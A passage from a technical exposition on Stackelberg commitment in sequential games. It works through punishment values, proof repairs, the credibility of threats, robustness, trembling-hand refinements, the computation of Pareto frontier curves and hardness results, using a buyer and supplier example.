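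The test also uses the plan that the leader drew. In the first section's example from Bošanský and colleagues, the leader tosses a coin and recommends "right" on heads and "left" on tails. If the coin lands heads and the follower goes left, the moves so far match those of an obedient follower after tails, but the leader knows how the coin landed and can punish the deviation.

Lemma 1 in the paper is the claim that if the follower does best by obeying Π, they also do best by obeying pa(Π, {2}), and the leader's expected payoff is the same under both.

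The printed definition mistakenly depends on who is acting now instead of who deviated first. When the rule applies only to the follower, the printed version keeps the original action at every state where the leader acts, so it never changes the leader's threats. For example, suppose the buyer plans to pay half the time and carry on after cheating. The buyer acts at C, so the printed rule leaves "carry on" in place, and cheating is still worth 5.

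Lemma 1 remains true under the printed rule, but only because the leader's strategy hasn't changed. The problem appears in the paper's next step, which relies on the new threats being as harsh as possible. That step would imply that the supplier is willing to deliver for an expected 3 when it could get 5 by cheating. The intended meaning is clear from the appendix, where Zhang and colleagues assume that the leader follows π₂ after a deviation. The slip also doesn't matter when the rule applies to both players, as it does in their algorithm for EFCE. The same wording appears in their 2023 conference paper.

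### A proof through best responses

The proof in the appendix also needs a small repair. Zhang and colleagues fix a strategy for the follower and claim that it earns at least as much against the original threat as against the harshest one, which isn't true of every strategy.

Replacing a threat with the harshest punishment can raise the payoff of a follower who plays badly after deviating. Suppose that after a deviation the leader chooses X or Y. X lets the follower choose between payoffs of 10 and 0, while Y gives the follower 5. A follower who plays well would get 10 after X, so Y is the harshest punishment. But for a follower who deviates and would then foolishly pick 0 after X, replacing the threat of X with Y raises the payoff from 0 to 5.

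The lemma is still correct because a follower deciding whether to disobey compares obeying with the best way of disobeying, which is worth 10 against X and 5 against Y. The proof should therefore compare best responses.

Let Π be a plan that the follower obeys and Π′ = pa(Π, {2}). Take any on-path history h that leads to a state s where the follower acts, and let a be the recommended action. Let σ be any way of disobeying, and let a′ be its first action. As in the previous section, Q(s,a′) is the reward from a′ plus the average of V over the next states.

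- Under Π′, σ is worth at most Q(s,a′). The follower collects r₂(s,a′), and from the next state s′ the leader's punishment holds them to V(s′).
- Under Π, some way of disobeying that also starts with a′ is worth at least Q(s,a′). The follower plays a′ and then makes the recorded choices, which secure V(s′) against anything the leader does.
- Since the follower does best by obeying Π, obeying is worth at least as much as this, and so at least Q(s,a′).
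- Obeying is worth the same under Π′ as under Π, because the two plans differ only off the path.

Putting these together gives

value of obeying Π′ = value of obeying Π ≥ Q(s,a′) ≥ value of σ under Π′.

Since σ was any way of disobeying, the follower does best by obeying Π′. The leader gets the same payoff because on-path play is the same.

The proof also covers random plans. After hearing a, the follower may not know which plan the leader drew, and the original threats may differ between plans. But the recorded choices secure V(s′) against each threat, so they also secure it on average. In the X and Y example, the original threat lets the follower get 10, and the proof needs only that the follower could get at least Q, which is 5.

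The proof does not use the leader's rewards. It does assume that the leader knows r₂, notices any deviation and responds as announced, and that the follower never disobeys by accident.

### Will the leader go through with it?

If the supplier cheats anyway, the buyer would rather not sue, so a supplier who expects the buyer to reconsider will ignore the threat. The result therefore applies only to a leader who cannot reconsider. A later section covers threats by players who have made no commitment.

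*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) discusses a way to describe commitment without any special assumption about willpower. One can add a first move to the game, in which the leader chooses a strategy that is then carried out automatically. Backward induction in this larger game gives the same result as commitment in the original one. The buyer no longer makes a decision at C, so it has nothing to reconsider. Conitzer argues that commitment is still worth studying separately, even though one can always translate it in this way.

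His example is a game in which two players choose at the same time. The row player chooses U or D and the column player L or R, with these payoffs:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |
| D | (0, 0) | (2, 1) |

U is better for the row player whatever the column player does, so the column player chooses L, and each gets 1. If the row player can commit to D, with no way to switch back to U, the column player chooses R, and the row player gets 2 instead of 1. Committing to U and D with equal probability makes the column player indifferent between L and R, and if they then choose R, the row player gets 2.5.

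The translation makes a threat credible only if the leader really has such a first move, for example through a contract, a law or a machine that the leader cannot stop. Ling and colleagues appeal to repetition instead, arguing that if the leader goes back on the commitment, the follower will respond differently in future, which will hurt the leader.

In the buyer's game, suing a supplier who has cheated costs the buyer 3. Suppose that if the buyer doesn't sue, later suppliers still trust it to pay as announced but no longer believe it will sue. Its payoff per order then falls from 8 to 20/3, a loss of 4/3. Ignoring any discount for delay, the total loss exceeds 3 if at least three more orders remain. With only one or two left, the buyer would do better not to sue, and a supplier who knows this has no reason to fear a suit.

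The leader also has to notice the deviation. In a turn-taking game with open moves it always does, because both players see every action. If the buyer couldn't tell cheating from a parcel lost in the post, it would sometimes sue honest suppliers, so it would have to count the cost of suits even when everyone followed the plan. Hidden information is covered later.

### When the leader doesn't know the follower's rewards

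The buyer can work out the value of cheating only if it knows the supplier's payoffs. Suppose some suppliers have better lawyers, and fighting at D brings them 8 instead of 2. Being sued is then worth ½ × 8 = 4 to them, which is more than the 3 they get when the buyer carries on, so carrying on is the harshest punishment for these suppliers.

No single threat is harshest for both types. If the buyer threatens to sue and pays half the time, ordinary suppliers deliver and the buyer gets 8. Suppliers with good lawyers get 3 by delivering and 2 + 4 = 6 by cheating, so they cheat, and the buyer gets nothing from them. If the buyer threatens only to carry on and pays with probability 5/6, both types deliver and the buyer gets 20/3. A buyer that can't tell the types apart therefore does better by threatening to sue only if fewer than one supplier in six has a good lawyer.

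The leader can estimate how common each type is, as in this calculation, or prepare for the worst. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017) take the second approach in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead*. They assume that the leader knows only a set of possible rewards for the follower and chooses the strategy that does best against the least favourable rewards in that set. With the two types above, the leader carries on and pays with probability 5/6, which guarantees 20/3, while threatening to sue guarantees nothing.

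When the leader knows only an interval for each of the follower's payoffs, Kroer and colleagues can find the leader's strategy with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. This program is roughly the same size as the one for exactly known payoffs.

Small errors matter too, because the best plan leaves the supplier exactly indifferent. If fighting is worth 2.2 to the supplier, cheating is worth 3.1, which is more than the expected payment of 3. The supplier then cheats, and the buyer's payoff drops from 8 to 0. The buyer can sometimes allow for such errors with only a small loss, however. Suppose the buyer knows only that fighting is worth between 1 and 3. Cheating is then worth at most 3.5, so the buyer pays with probability 7/12 and gets 23/3, or about 7.67. Suing remains the harsher threat as long as fighting is worth less than 6 to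 the supplier, so with an error of this size the buyer still threatens to sue and only has to change the promised probability of payment.

The follower does not need to know the leader's rewards. As Kroer and colleagues point out, the leader announces the strategy, so the follower does not have to predict it. The supplier does not need to know how much the buyer would lose by suing, as long as it believes that the buyer will sue.

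A threat works only if the follower thinks far enough ahead. Kroer and colleagues also study followers who look only a fixed number of steps into the game and then estimate the value of the positions they reach. A supplier who looked one move ahead and valued everything later at zero would compare 2 for cheating with 0 for delivering, and would cheat whatever the buyer had threatened or promised.

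### When the follower disobeys by accident

So far the supplier has cheated only when it wanted to. Suppose now that a supplier who means to deliver ends up cheating with probability q, perhaps because an employee ships the wrong goods. The buyer responds as if the cheating were deliberate. The slip does not change what the supplier prefers, since it still wants to deliver if 6p is at least the value of cheating. The buyer's payments therefore stay the same, but now it sometimes has to carry out its threat. Its expected payoff is

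- 8(1 − q) if it threatens to sue;
- (20/3)(1 − q) + 3q if it threatens to carry on.

At q = 0.01 these are 7.92 and 6.63, and at q = 0.4 they are 4.8 and 5.2. They are equal at q = 4/13, or about 31%, and the milder threat is better when q is higher. Randomizing between the threats never beats the better one, because the buyer's payoff is linear in the probability of suing.

The same comparison works for any two threats. Suppose the harsher one raises the leader's payoff by G when the follower obeys and lowers it by L when the follower slips. The harsher threat is better as long as q, the probability of a slip, is less than G/(G + L). Here G is 4/3 and L is 3. If legal fees raised the cost of suing so that L was 100, the limit would be 1/76, or about 1.3%. The leader can therefore ignore what it would lose by carrying out a threat only if the threat is certain never to be needed. If that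 loss is very large, the threat can be a bad idea even when slips are rare.

If the follower would obey under either threat, the leader does better with the milder one if there is any chance of a slip. In the variant where the buyer always pays, the leader gets 6(1 − q) by threatening to sue and 6(1 − q) + 3q by threatening to carry on, where q is the chance of a slip.

The leader also has a reason to choose carefully among equally harsh punishments. In *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Extensive-Form Games with Commitment*, Farina, Marchesi and colleagues give a game in which the leader can end play at (5, 5), with the leader's payoff listed first, or let the follower move. The follower can then choose (10, 1) or hand the move back to the leader, who chooses between (0, 0) and (1, 0). Both of the leader's final options give the follower 0, so threatening either one leads the follower to choose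 (10, 1). But if the follower hands the move back by mistake, the leader gets 1 from (1, 0) and nothing from (0, 0). Zhang and colleagues are right that ties between punishments do not affect their results, but this depends on the follower never making such a mistake.

A leader who is unsure of the follower's rewards cannot solve this problem by preparing for the worst. If the leader in this game worries that the follower might like (1, 0), the cautious choice is to threaten (0, 0), because the follower will then choose (10, 1) whatever they think of (1, 0). But if the follower slips, the leader gets 0 instead of the 1 they would have got by threatening (1, 0).

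The leader's own mistakes can matter more. In another game from Farina and colleagues, the follower chooses between (1, 1) and letting the leader move, and the leader then chooses between (10, 1) and (0, 0). The leader commits to (10, 1). The follower gets 1 either way and, under the usual convention, breaks the tie in the leader's favor, so the leader gets 10. But if there is any chance that the leader will pick (0, 0) by mistake, letting the leader move is worth less than 1 to the follower. The follower then takes (1, 1), and the leader's payoff falls from 10 to 1.

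The buyer's plan also relies on a tie, since the supplier gets 3 whether it delivers or cheats. But the buyer can break the tie by paying a little more often. Paying with probability 0.51 gives the supplier 3.06 and leaves the buyer with 7.96. The leader in the other game cannot do this, because no outcome it could offer gives the follower more than 1.

Farina and colleagues also prove that, as the probability of slips shrinks to zero, the leader's best commitments approach a Stackelberg equilibrium of the original game under at least one rule for breaking the follower's ties. That rule may not be the one that favours the leader.

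Marchesi, Farina and colleagues (2018), in *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium*, turn this into a stricter definition of a good commitment. The leader's strategy must be optimal at every point in the game, including points the players reach only by mistake, taking into account the follower's response to any change. This rules out needless losses such as choosing (0, 0) over (1, 0), but it still allows suing. If the buyer carried on at C without raising its payments, the supplier would cheat on purpose, and the buyer would get 3 instead of almost 8.

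To compute such a commitment, Marchesi and colleagues require each player to choose every sequence of moves with at least some small probability. They then solve a linear program for the leader's best plan of recommendations, which affect only the follower's deliberate moves. A search over the recommendations finds a plan that gives the follower one definite instruction at each point. They tested the method on a patrol game and a card game, and found approximate solutions for games with thousands of nodes. In *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020), the players may make mistakes while following a mediator's recommendations. Computing such an equilibrium is no harder than computing an ordinary extensive-form correlated equilibrium (EFCE).

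Both approaches give up the simplification that made the harshest threat attractive, which was that the leader could ignore its own rewards after a deviation. When slips have a fixed positive probability, those rewards matter, and the best threat depends on how likely a slip is and how much the leader gains from promising the follower less. A single backward pass over the follower's rewards is no longer enough to find that threat.

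## How the punishment values shape the leader's plan

If the follower never deviates by mistake, the leader can choose every threat in advance with one backward pass over the follower's rewards. The leader then only has to plan its own moves and its advice to the follower for as long as both keep to the agreement. The punishment values constrain this part of the plan by setting the minimum reward that the follower must expect from obeying.

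### A floor at each of the follower's states

Suppose both players have followed the plan so far, it is the follower's turn at state s, and the leader recommends action a. As the previous section showed, if the leader punishes as hard as possible, playing another action a′ is worth at most Q(s,a′) to the follower. The largest of these values is V(s), the punishment value uᵖ(s).

Lemma 2 in the 2023 paper by Zhang and colleagues turns this into a test. If the leader uses the harshest threats, the follower has no reason to disobey as long as, at each of the follower's states s on the path, after every on-path history and every recommendation a,

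(the follower's onward utility from obeying a) ≥ uᵖ(s).

Theorem 1 combines this test with the earlier result that the harshest threats never lower the leader's payoff. For any number x, some plan that the follower obeys gives the leader at least x if and only if some plan that passes the test does. The leader can therefore ignore threats and search only among the plans that pass, which Zhang and colleagues call feasible.

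In the buyer's game, the supplier acts at A and D, where the backward pass gave V(A) = 3 and V(D) = 2. So the supplier must expect at least 3 at A, whether the buyer advises delivering or cheating, and at least 2 at D. The buyer can never successfully advise the supplier to settle at D, because settling gives the supplier only 1, less than the required 2. The values at B and C were needed to find V(A), but they set no minimums because the buyer acts there.

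The floor depends only on the state. The history doesn't affect it, because the punishment values are the same after every history. The recommendation doesn't affect it either. A recommendation can reveal something about what the leader has drawn, but that information is useless to a follower who disobeys, because the leader then drops the plan and plays the recorded punishment, which is the same whatever plan the leader drew. For example, a supplier who learned that the buyer was going to keep the goods would be much less keen to deliver, but would still get exactly 3 from cheating.

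This argument requires the players to take turns. If both moved at once at s, the leader's move there would still follow the original plan, and the recommendation could give information about that move. The value of disobeying would then depend on the recommendation as well as the state.

The test uses V(s), the largest Q(s,a′) over all actions at s, including the recommended one, even though playing the recommended action is not disobedience. For example, a supplier whom the buyer advises to cheat can disobey only by delivering, which is worth 0 under punishment, but the floor is still 3.

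However, the stricter floor rules out no additional plans. If the floors hold at later states, the follower's onward utility at every later on-path state s′ is at least V(s′). Where the follower acts, the floor guarantees this directly. Where the leader acts, any action gives the follower its reward plus an average of numbers that are at least V, so the total is at least the smallest Q at that state, which is V(s′). Obeying a at s is therefore worth at least r₂(s,a) + Σ P(s,a,s′)V(s′) = Q(s,a). Working back from the last state shows that the comparison with the recommended action holds automatically. In the example, a supplier who follows the buyer's advice to cheat gets 2 at once and at least V(C) = 1 later, for a total of at least 3.

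### What is left to plan

With the floors in place, the problem has only one decision-maker. The leader maximises their own payoff by choosing both players' actions, subject to the floors. This resembles a constrained Markov decision process, in which a planner maximises one total while keeping another, such as cost, within a limit. *Efficient Algorithms for Planning with Participation Constraints* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2022) points out that a memoryless plan is optimal for those problems and that linear programming finds it. The leader's problem is different because each of the follower's states has its own floor, and the leader may have to remember which of those states play has passed through.

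Suppose chance sends half of the buyer's orders to state A, as before, and the other half to a new state A′, where an inspector is present and the supplier can only deliver. Delivery leads to B in both cases. The floor is 3 at A but 0 at A′, because the supplier cannot cheat there. The buyer's best plan is to pay half the time after A and never after A′, which brings 8 and 10, or 9 on average. A buyer without memory must pay with the same probability in both cases. Paying half the time then brings 8, and never paying brings only (3 + 10)/2 = 6.5, because the supplier cheats at A. Memory therefore raises the buyer's average payoff by 1, even though the game after B does not depend on how play got there.

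The loss from using a memoryless plan can be much larger in proportion. In the stay-or-quit games from the first section, which the 2022 paper covers, quitting is worth 0, so every floor is 0. In one of the paper's examples, two routes lead to the same state, and the leader gets 1/2 by acting differently depending on the route. Any memoryless plan that keeps the follower from quitting gives the leader 0.

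### Curves of possible trade-offs

A plan with memory can specify a different action after each of exponentially many histories, so the leader cannot simply list the possible plans and compare them. Zhang and colleagues instead describe the utilities that the plans can achieve. For a state s and an action a, each plan for the rest of the game that meets the floors at states after s gives a pair of onward utilities, x for the leader and y for the follower, which include the rewards from a. The upper right edge of the set of these pairs is the Pareto frontier curve f(s,a), where neither player can get more without the other getting less.

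The floor at s itself plays no part in the curve. One applies it afterwards by cutting off the part of the curve that lies below it. The buyer's game has these curves:

| State and action | Curve (leader, follower) | Floor | Leader's best point that meets the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, settle | the point (1, 1) | 2 | none |
| D, fight | the point (0, 2) | 2 | (0, 2) |
| C, carry on | the point (3, 3) | none | (3, 3) |
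| C, sue | the point (0, 1) | none | (0, 1) |
| B, keep | the point (10, 0) | none | (10, 0) |
| B, pay | the point (6, 6) | none | (6, 6) |
| A, deliver | the segment from (10, 0) to (6, 6) | 3 | (8, 3) |
| A, cheat | the point (3, 5) | 3 | (3, 5) |

After "deliver", the buyer can keep, pay, or choose between them by lottery, which gives every point on the segment. After "cheat", the buyer can carry on, which gives (3, 5), or sue, which gives (0, 3). Carrying on is better for both players, so the curve after "cheat" is a single point. Under the buyer's best plan, the seller delivers and the buyer gets 8. The previous section found the same number by assuming that the buyer pays with some probability p, but the curves cover every plan the buyer could make.

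These curves are always concave, meaning they never dip inwards, because the leader can mix plans. If two plans both meet the floors after s, the leader can secretly toss a weighted coin and follow whichever plan it selects. Each player's expected payoff is then a weighted average of their payoffs from the two plans.

The new plan must also meet the floors. When play reaches a later state s′ and the follower hears a recommendation, they may think one of the plans more likely than the coin's weights suggest, because that plan makes this recommendation more often. But the follower's utility from s′ onward is still a weighted average of their utilities under the two plans. Both are at least uᵖ(s′), so the average is too. This works because the floor at s′ is the same under both plans.

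Each curve consists of straight pieces, but there may be too many pieces to store. If an action can lead to several states by chance, its curve is an average of later curves and can have as many pieces as those curves combined. One later curve can also contribute to many earlier ones. The 2022 paper notes that a curve can have exponentially many pieces, so an efficient algorithm has to avoid writing the curves out.

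### Evaluating a curve in one direction

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm finds single points on the curves. Given a pair of weights α = (α₁, α₂), called a direction, it finds the point (x, y) on f(s,a) that maximizes α₁x + α₂y. The direction (1, 0) gives the leader's best point, (0, 1) gives the follower's best point, and (½, ½) gives the point with the largest sum x + y.

Lemma 4 in the 2023 paper shows how to find such a point from points on later curves:

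```
eval(s, a, α):
    total = (r1(s,a), r2(s,a))
    for each state s' that a can lead to, except the end:
        for each action a' at s':
            q[a'] = eval(s', a', α)
            if the follower acts at s' and q[a'] is below the floor:
                q[a'] = the pivotal point of (s', a')
        best = the q[a'] with the largest value of α·q[a']
        total = total + P(s,a,s') * best
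    return total
```

The leader plans by backward induction, with a pair of numbers in place of a single value. The induction takes the maximum at both players' states because the leader now chooses both players' actions. Once the weights are fixed, the quantity to maximise is an average over the possible next states, so the leader can plan for each one separately.

The pivotal point of (s′, a′) is the point on the curve f(s′,a′) that is best for the leader among those that meet the floor. If the best point in direction α lies below the floor, α₁x + α₂y decreases as one moves up the curve from that point, because the curve is concave. The best point that meets the floor is therefore the lowest one, where the curve crosses the floor. For "deliver" at A, the pivotal point is (8, 3).

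A problem in the 2022 paper shows how much fixing the weights helps. Chance picks one of several items, each with a size and a value. The leader can then take the item, which gives the leader its value and lowers the follower's payoff by its size. The follower's floor at the start limits the total size of the items that the leader plans to take. If lotteries are not allowed, the leader must find the most valuable set of items that fits within the limit. This is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

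With fixed weights, the leader can decide on each item separately, taking it if α₁ × value exceeds α₂ × size. Suppose the limit is 10 and the items have sizes 6, 5 and 5 and values 12, 9 and 8. Without lotteries, the best choice is the two items of size 5, for a total value of 17. With lotteries, the leader can always take the first item and take the second with probability 4/5. The expected total size is then 6 + 4 = 10, and the expected total value is 19.2. The leader's expected payoff is a third of the total value in each case, since chance picks each item a third of the time. So lotteries raise the leader's payoff and make the best plan easier to find.

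### Finding where the floor cuts the curve

The procedure above needs the pivotal points of later states, so the algorithm finds the pivotal points of each state in order from last to first. At a follower's state s, it first evaluates the curve for each action in the directions (0, 1) and (1, 0). If even the follower's best point is below the floor, as with "settle" at D, no plan can persuade the follower to take that action, and the algorithm records (−n, −n), which is too low for any later step to choose. If the leader's best point meets the floor, it is the pivotal point.

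Otherwise the curve crosses the floor somewhere in between, and the algorithm finds the crossing by binary search. It evaluates the curve in the direction halfway between the current two and keeps whichever half still contains the crossing. For "deliver" at A, where the floor is 3, the search begins like this:

| Direction (leader, follower) | Weighted value of keeping | Weighted value of paying | Point found | Meets the floor? |
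|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | 6 | (6, 6) | yes |
| (1, 0) | 10 | 6 | (10, 0) | no |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 5 | 6 | (6, 6) | yes |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 7.5 | 6 | (10, 0) | no |
| (0.625, 0.375) | 6.25 | 6 | (10, 0) | no |
| (0.5625, 0.4375) | 5.625 | 6 | (6, 6) | yes |

The directions close in on (0.6, 0.4), in which keeping and paying are equally good. The points on either side are (10, 0) and (6, 6), the two ends of the piece that crosses the floor. The algorithm combines them in the proportions that give the follower exactly 3:

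x = (6 − 3)/(6 − 0) × 10 + (3 − 0)/(6 − 0) × 6 = 8.

For the answer to be exact, the search has to continue until no other corner of the curve can lie between the two points. Zhang and colleagues stop when the two directions, each with weights adding up to 1, differ by less than

1/(3n · 2^(2n²L)),

where n is the number of states and all rewards and probabilities have at most L binary digits after the point. The difference here is the sum of the differences in the two weights.

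The stopping width comes from a bound on how many binary digits the coordinates can have. Like the values in the first backward pass, the follower's coordinates gain at most L binary digits with each step back. The leader's coordinates can gain digits faster, because finding a pivotal point involves dividing by a difference between two of the follower's payoffs. Each such division can multiply the denominator by about 2^(nL), and there can be one at each of n steps. According to the paper, all coordinates are therefore multiples of 1/C for some whole number C of at most 2^(n²L). This limits the denominators of the slopes of neighbouring pieces, so two different slopes cannot be arbitrarily close. If the directions are closer together than two different slopes can be, there can be no corner between them.

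The printed proof has two small errors. It finds a denominator for one action at a time, but C has to work for all m actions at a state, so the argument supports only C ≤ 2^(mn²L). It also bounds the product of two horizontal distances by n, but the product can be as large as n²/4. Stopping the search at 1/(3n² · 2^(2mn²L)) fixes both. The search then needs roughly m times as many steps, which does not affect the paper's main claim about running time.

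Even the printed width is extremely small. Dividing the rewards in the buyer's game by 16 puts them between 0 and 1 with L = 4, and the game has five states including the end, so the width is 1/(15 · 2^200). The algorithm halves the interval 205 times to reach this width, although in this game it has the right two points from the start. Such a precise search is practical because the number of halvings grows only in proportion to the number of digits in the width.

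### How much work it takes

The procedure's running time would be exponential if it recomputed a point every time it needed one. Evaluating one action at the first state could require evaluating all actions at all later states, and each of these could require the same for the states after it. With n states and m actions at each, this takes (m + 1)^(n−2) evaluations. For 40 states and two actions, that is about 1.35 × 10¹⁸ for a single direction.

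The algorithm therefore stores every result. For one direction, it evaluates each action at each state before the end at most once, which gives at most 78 evaluations in this example. New directions appear only during the binary searches, and the algorithm runs at most one search for each action at each of the follower's states. A search tries about 2n²L directions, so there are at most about 2n³mL directions in all. Each direction needs up to nm evaluations, and each evaluation needs at most nm look-ups of earlier results. The total is on the order of n⁵m³L look-ups.

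According to Theorem 2 in the paper, the algorithm finds the leader's payoff in an SEFCE, the best plan of step-by-step recommendations that the follower will obey, in time polynomial in n, m and L. The count above is a crude upper limit, and many games will need far fewer steps. For a game with 40 states, two actions and L = 10, the limit is about 16 billion look-ups, some involving numbers thousands of digits long, while computing the punishment values takes fewer than 3,200 multiplications.

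### Reading off the plan

The algorithm returns the leader's payoff and the stored points, and the leader still has to turn these into moves. A full list of moves could be exponentially long because the plan may depend on the history. Zhang and colleagues give a second procedure that computes the next move whenever the leader needs one.

The leader keeps track of a direction, which starts at (1, 0). As long as the best point in this direction meets the floor, the leader plays or recommends the action that leads to it, and the direction stays the same. If the point is below the floor, the plan has to use the pivotal point, a mixture of the two points that the search found on either side. The leader then chooses one of the two by lottery, with the mixture's probabilities, and continues in the direction that leads to it.

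In the buyer's game, the best point after "deliver" in the direction (1, 0) is (10, 0), whose second coordinate is below the floor of 3. The pivotal point (8, 3) is halfway between (10, 0) and (6, 6), so the buyer tosses a fair coin in secret. The two new directions lie just on either side of (0.6, 0.4), and the buyer pays at B in one and keeps the goods in the other.

In the version with inspected orders, a supplier at A′ has a floor of 0, and (10, 0) meets it. The direction therefore stays at (1, 0), and the buyer keeps the goods. The direction is all the buyer needs to remember about how play got to B. Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe it as a measure of how much the leader still has to compensate the follower. The weight on the follower's payoff can rise during play but never falls. They also note that their optimal plan uses a lottery only where a floor binds, and then between two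 actions.

A game in *Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games*, by Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, shows how the same procedure determines when to reveal the result of a lottery. The follower can stop immediately, with payoffs (0, 2), or continue. If they continue, they choose between left, which ends the game at (2, 1), and right, after which the leader chooses between (0, 3) and (ε, 0), where ε is a small positive number.

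The backward pass gives the follower punishment values of 0 at the leader's state, 1 at the choice between left and right, and 2 at the start. The curve after "go on" is the segment from (2, 1) to (0, 3). The follower must get at least 2, so the leader's best point on the segment is (1, 2), where the leader gets 1. To reach it, the leader tosses a fair coin after the follower goes on and before they choose between left and right. On heads, the leader recommends left. On tails, the leader recommends right and then chooses (0, 3). If the follower hears "left" and goes right, the leader punishes them with (ε, 0), so they do better to go left and get 1.

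As in the first section's coin-toss example, a leader who announced the result at the start would lose a follower who heard "left". Announcing it after the follower has chosen between left and right also fails, because the follower would always go right, for an average of 1.5, and so would prefer to stop at the start. The leader gets 0 in both cases. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the coin toss belongs to the state where the floor binds, and the follower learns the result only through the next recommendation, which is the right time in this example.

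Once the follower deviates, the leader switches to the recorded punishment, which requires no direction and no lottery.

### Memory makes the problem easier

Requiring the leader's plan to be memoryless, as the punishment is, makes the leader's problem harder. The leader then has to use the same action, or the same lottery over actions, at a state however play got there, whereas a leader with memory could choose separately for each history.

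*Asymmetrically Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) uses this to build games that encode logical formulas. In these games, one player pays the other at each step, and the two discount future payments at different rates. The follower chooses between two routes. On one, chance picks a clause of the formula and the leader chooses a literal (a variable or its negation) from it. On the other, chance picks a variable and the leader chooses it or its negation. Both routes lead to the same states, one for each literal, where the leader chooses between two endings.

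The leader reaches the target payoff only by choosing one ending after the clause route and the other after the variable route. A memoryless leader must choose the same ending at a literal's state whichever route led there, so the endings must form a consistent assignment of true and false. Such an assignment exists only if the formula is satisfiable, which is NP-hard to decide.

The same paper gives a small example in which the leader does better by remembering how play reached a state. If play reaches the state directly, the leader should always choose the same action there. But if the follower first took a detour that lowered its own payoff, the leader should choose that action with probability only 3/4, because the follower would otherwise refuse the detour.

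Allowing approximate answers doesn't remove the difficulty in general. Gan and Majumdar (2025), in *Value-Set Iteration*, study games in which a coordinator sends recommendations to several players who move simultaneously. They prove that finding a nearly optimal memoryless plan is NP-hard, even if the plan may leave the players a small incentive to disobey. This holds with two players besides the coordinator, at most four actions each and three steps. It also holds for plans that can depend on the time but not on the rest of the history.

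Letchford and colleagues, whose games also allow simultaneous moves, find that the leader's problem is still NP-hard when the leader can remember a fixed number of past rounds, with or without recommendations. When the leader can remember every past round, Letchford and colleagues can approximate the best plan if the leader can send recommendations, but the problem remains NP-hard if the leader cannot.

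## Other commitment problems that use the same values

So far the leader could remember the whole history, toss coins in secret and advise the follower at every step. Many leaders cannot do all of this. A firm may be able to publish a policy but not advise its customers, and the police usually cannot advise a burglar. Finding the best commitment for such a leader starts with the same backward pass over the follower's rewards, but the rest of the problem may be much easier or much harder.

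### Commitments without advice

Joshua Letchford and Vincent Conitzer studied leaders of this kind in a 2010 paper. The easiest case has no chance moves, and the leader has to fix one action at each state. Bošanský and colleagues solve it in three steps:

1. Compute the punishment values by backward induction.
2. Go forward from the start and work out the least total payoff that the follower must end up with if play is to reach each state. The leader's moves don't change this requirement. At a follower's state, it rises to the best punishment value among the follower's other actions, if that is higher. If several routes lead to the same state, the lowest requirement counts.
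3. Choose the leader's favourite ending among those that meet their requirements.

Suppose every suit in the buyer's game leads to state D, where the supplier settles or fights, so that the game has no chance moves. The supplier does best by fighting there, so cheating and then being sued is worth 2 + 2 = 4 to the supplier, compared with 3 when half of all suits fail.

| Ending | Total payoffs (buyer, supplier) | Least the supplier must get | Possible? |
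|---|---|---|---|
| deliver, keep | (10, 0) | 4 | no |
| deliver, pay | (6, 6) | 4 | yes |
| cheat, carry on | (3, 5) | 0 | yes |
| cheat, sue, settle | (1, 3) | 4 | no |
| cheat, sue, fight | (0, 4) | 3 | yes |

The buyer's best possible ending is to pay for delivered goods. Letchford and Conitzer solved the same problem by testing each ending with its own backward pass. The newer method is faster by a factor proportional to the number of endings.

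Letchford and Conitzer also considered leaders who have to pay for each commitment, for instance by drawing up a contract. The leader then wants the cheapest threat that works, which may not be the harshest. In the original buyer's game, suppose that each commitment costs 1. Committing to pay is enough, because the supplier gets 6 if paid and only 5 if it cheats and the buyer carries on. Committing to sue as well would waste 1. But if payment gave (8, 4) instead of (6, 6), committing to pay would not be enough. The buyer would have to commit to suing too, and would end up with 8 − 2 = 6 instead of the 3 it gets without any commitment.

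The punishment values alone aren't enough to solve this problem, because they measure only how harsh a threat can be. Letchford and Conitzer's algorithm therefore records the least the leader must give up to bring about each ending. The algorithm still runs in polynomial time when the game is a tree with no chance moves and the leader commits only to fixed actions.

### How chance makes the problem hard

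Finding the best commitment is NP-hard in games with chance moves, even when the game is a tree and both players see every move. Letchford and Conitzer proved this by encoding the knapsack problem as a game. There are N items, each with a size and a value, and a limit W on total size. The follower can end the game, with payoffs (0, −W) to the leader and follower, or let chance pick one of the items with equal probability. The follower then accepts the item, with payoffs (N × value, −N × size), or refuses it. After a refusal, the leader chooses between (0, 0) and (0, −N × size).

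If the leader is certain to respond harshly to a refusal, the follower is indifferent and, by the usual convention, accepts. If there is any chance of the milder response, the follower does better by refusing, and the leader gets nothing from the item. So the leader has to press for each item fully or not at all. The follower's average loss is the total size of the items that the leader presses for, and the follower will play on only if this total is at most W. The leader's best commitment is therefore to press for the most valuable set of items within this limit.

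The punishment values are still easy to compute, but deciding which states will be on the path is hard. Take the items from the previous section, with sizes 6, 5 and 5, values 12, 9 and 8, and a limit of 10. The backward pass gives −18, −15 and −15 at the three items, −16 for letting chance pick, and −10 at the start. These values determine how severely the leader can punish the follower at each item and that the follower's expected payoff must be at least −10 overall, but not which items the leader should get the follower to accept. If the leader wants the follower to accept an item, the state after a refusal is off-path, so the leader can threaten the harshest response there without lowering its own payoff. If the leader wants the follower to refuse the item, that state is on-path and the leader should choose (0, 0).

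A leader who can give advice avoids the difficulty by carrying out the lottery from the previous section. The leader always presses for the first item and tosses a weighted coin when chance picks the second. Depending on how the coin lands, the leader either recommends accepting and threatens the harsh response, or recommends refusing and then chooses (0, 0). Without advice, the leader can toss the same coin, but the follower doesn't know how it landed and refuses.

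Advice also simplifies the trade-off curve. Without advice, there are eight sets of items to consider (2^N in general). With advice, the curve has four corners (N + 1 in general), at (0, 0), (12, −6), (21, −11) and (29, −16).

The proof relies on the follower breaking ties in the leader's favour. Farina and colleagues showed that the hardness doesn't depend on this convention. Even when the follower may break ties in any way, it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has a Stackelberg equilibrium that gives the leader at least a given payoff.

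### Rounding the leader's payoff

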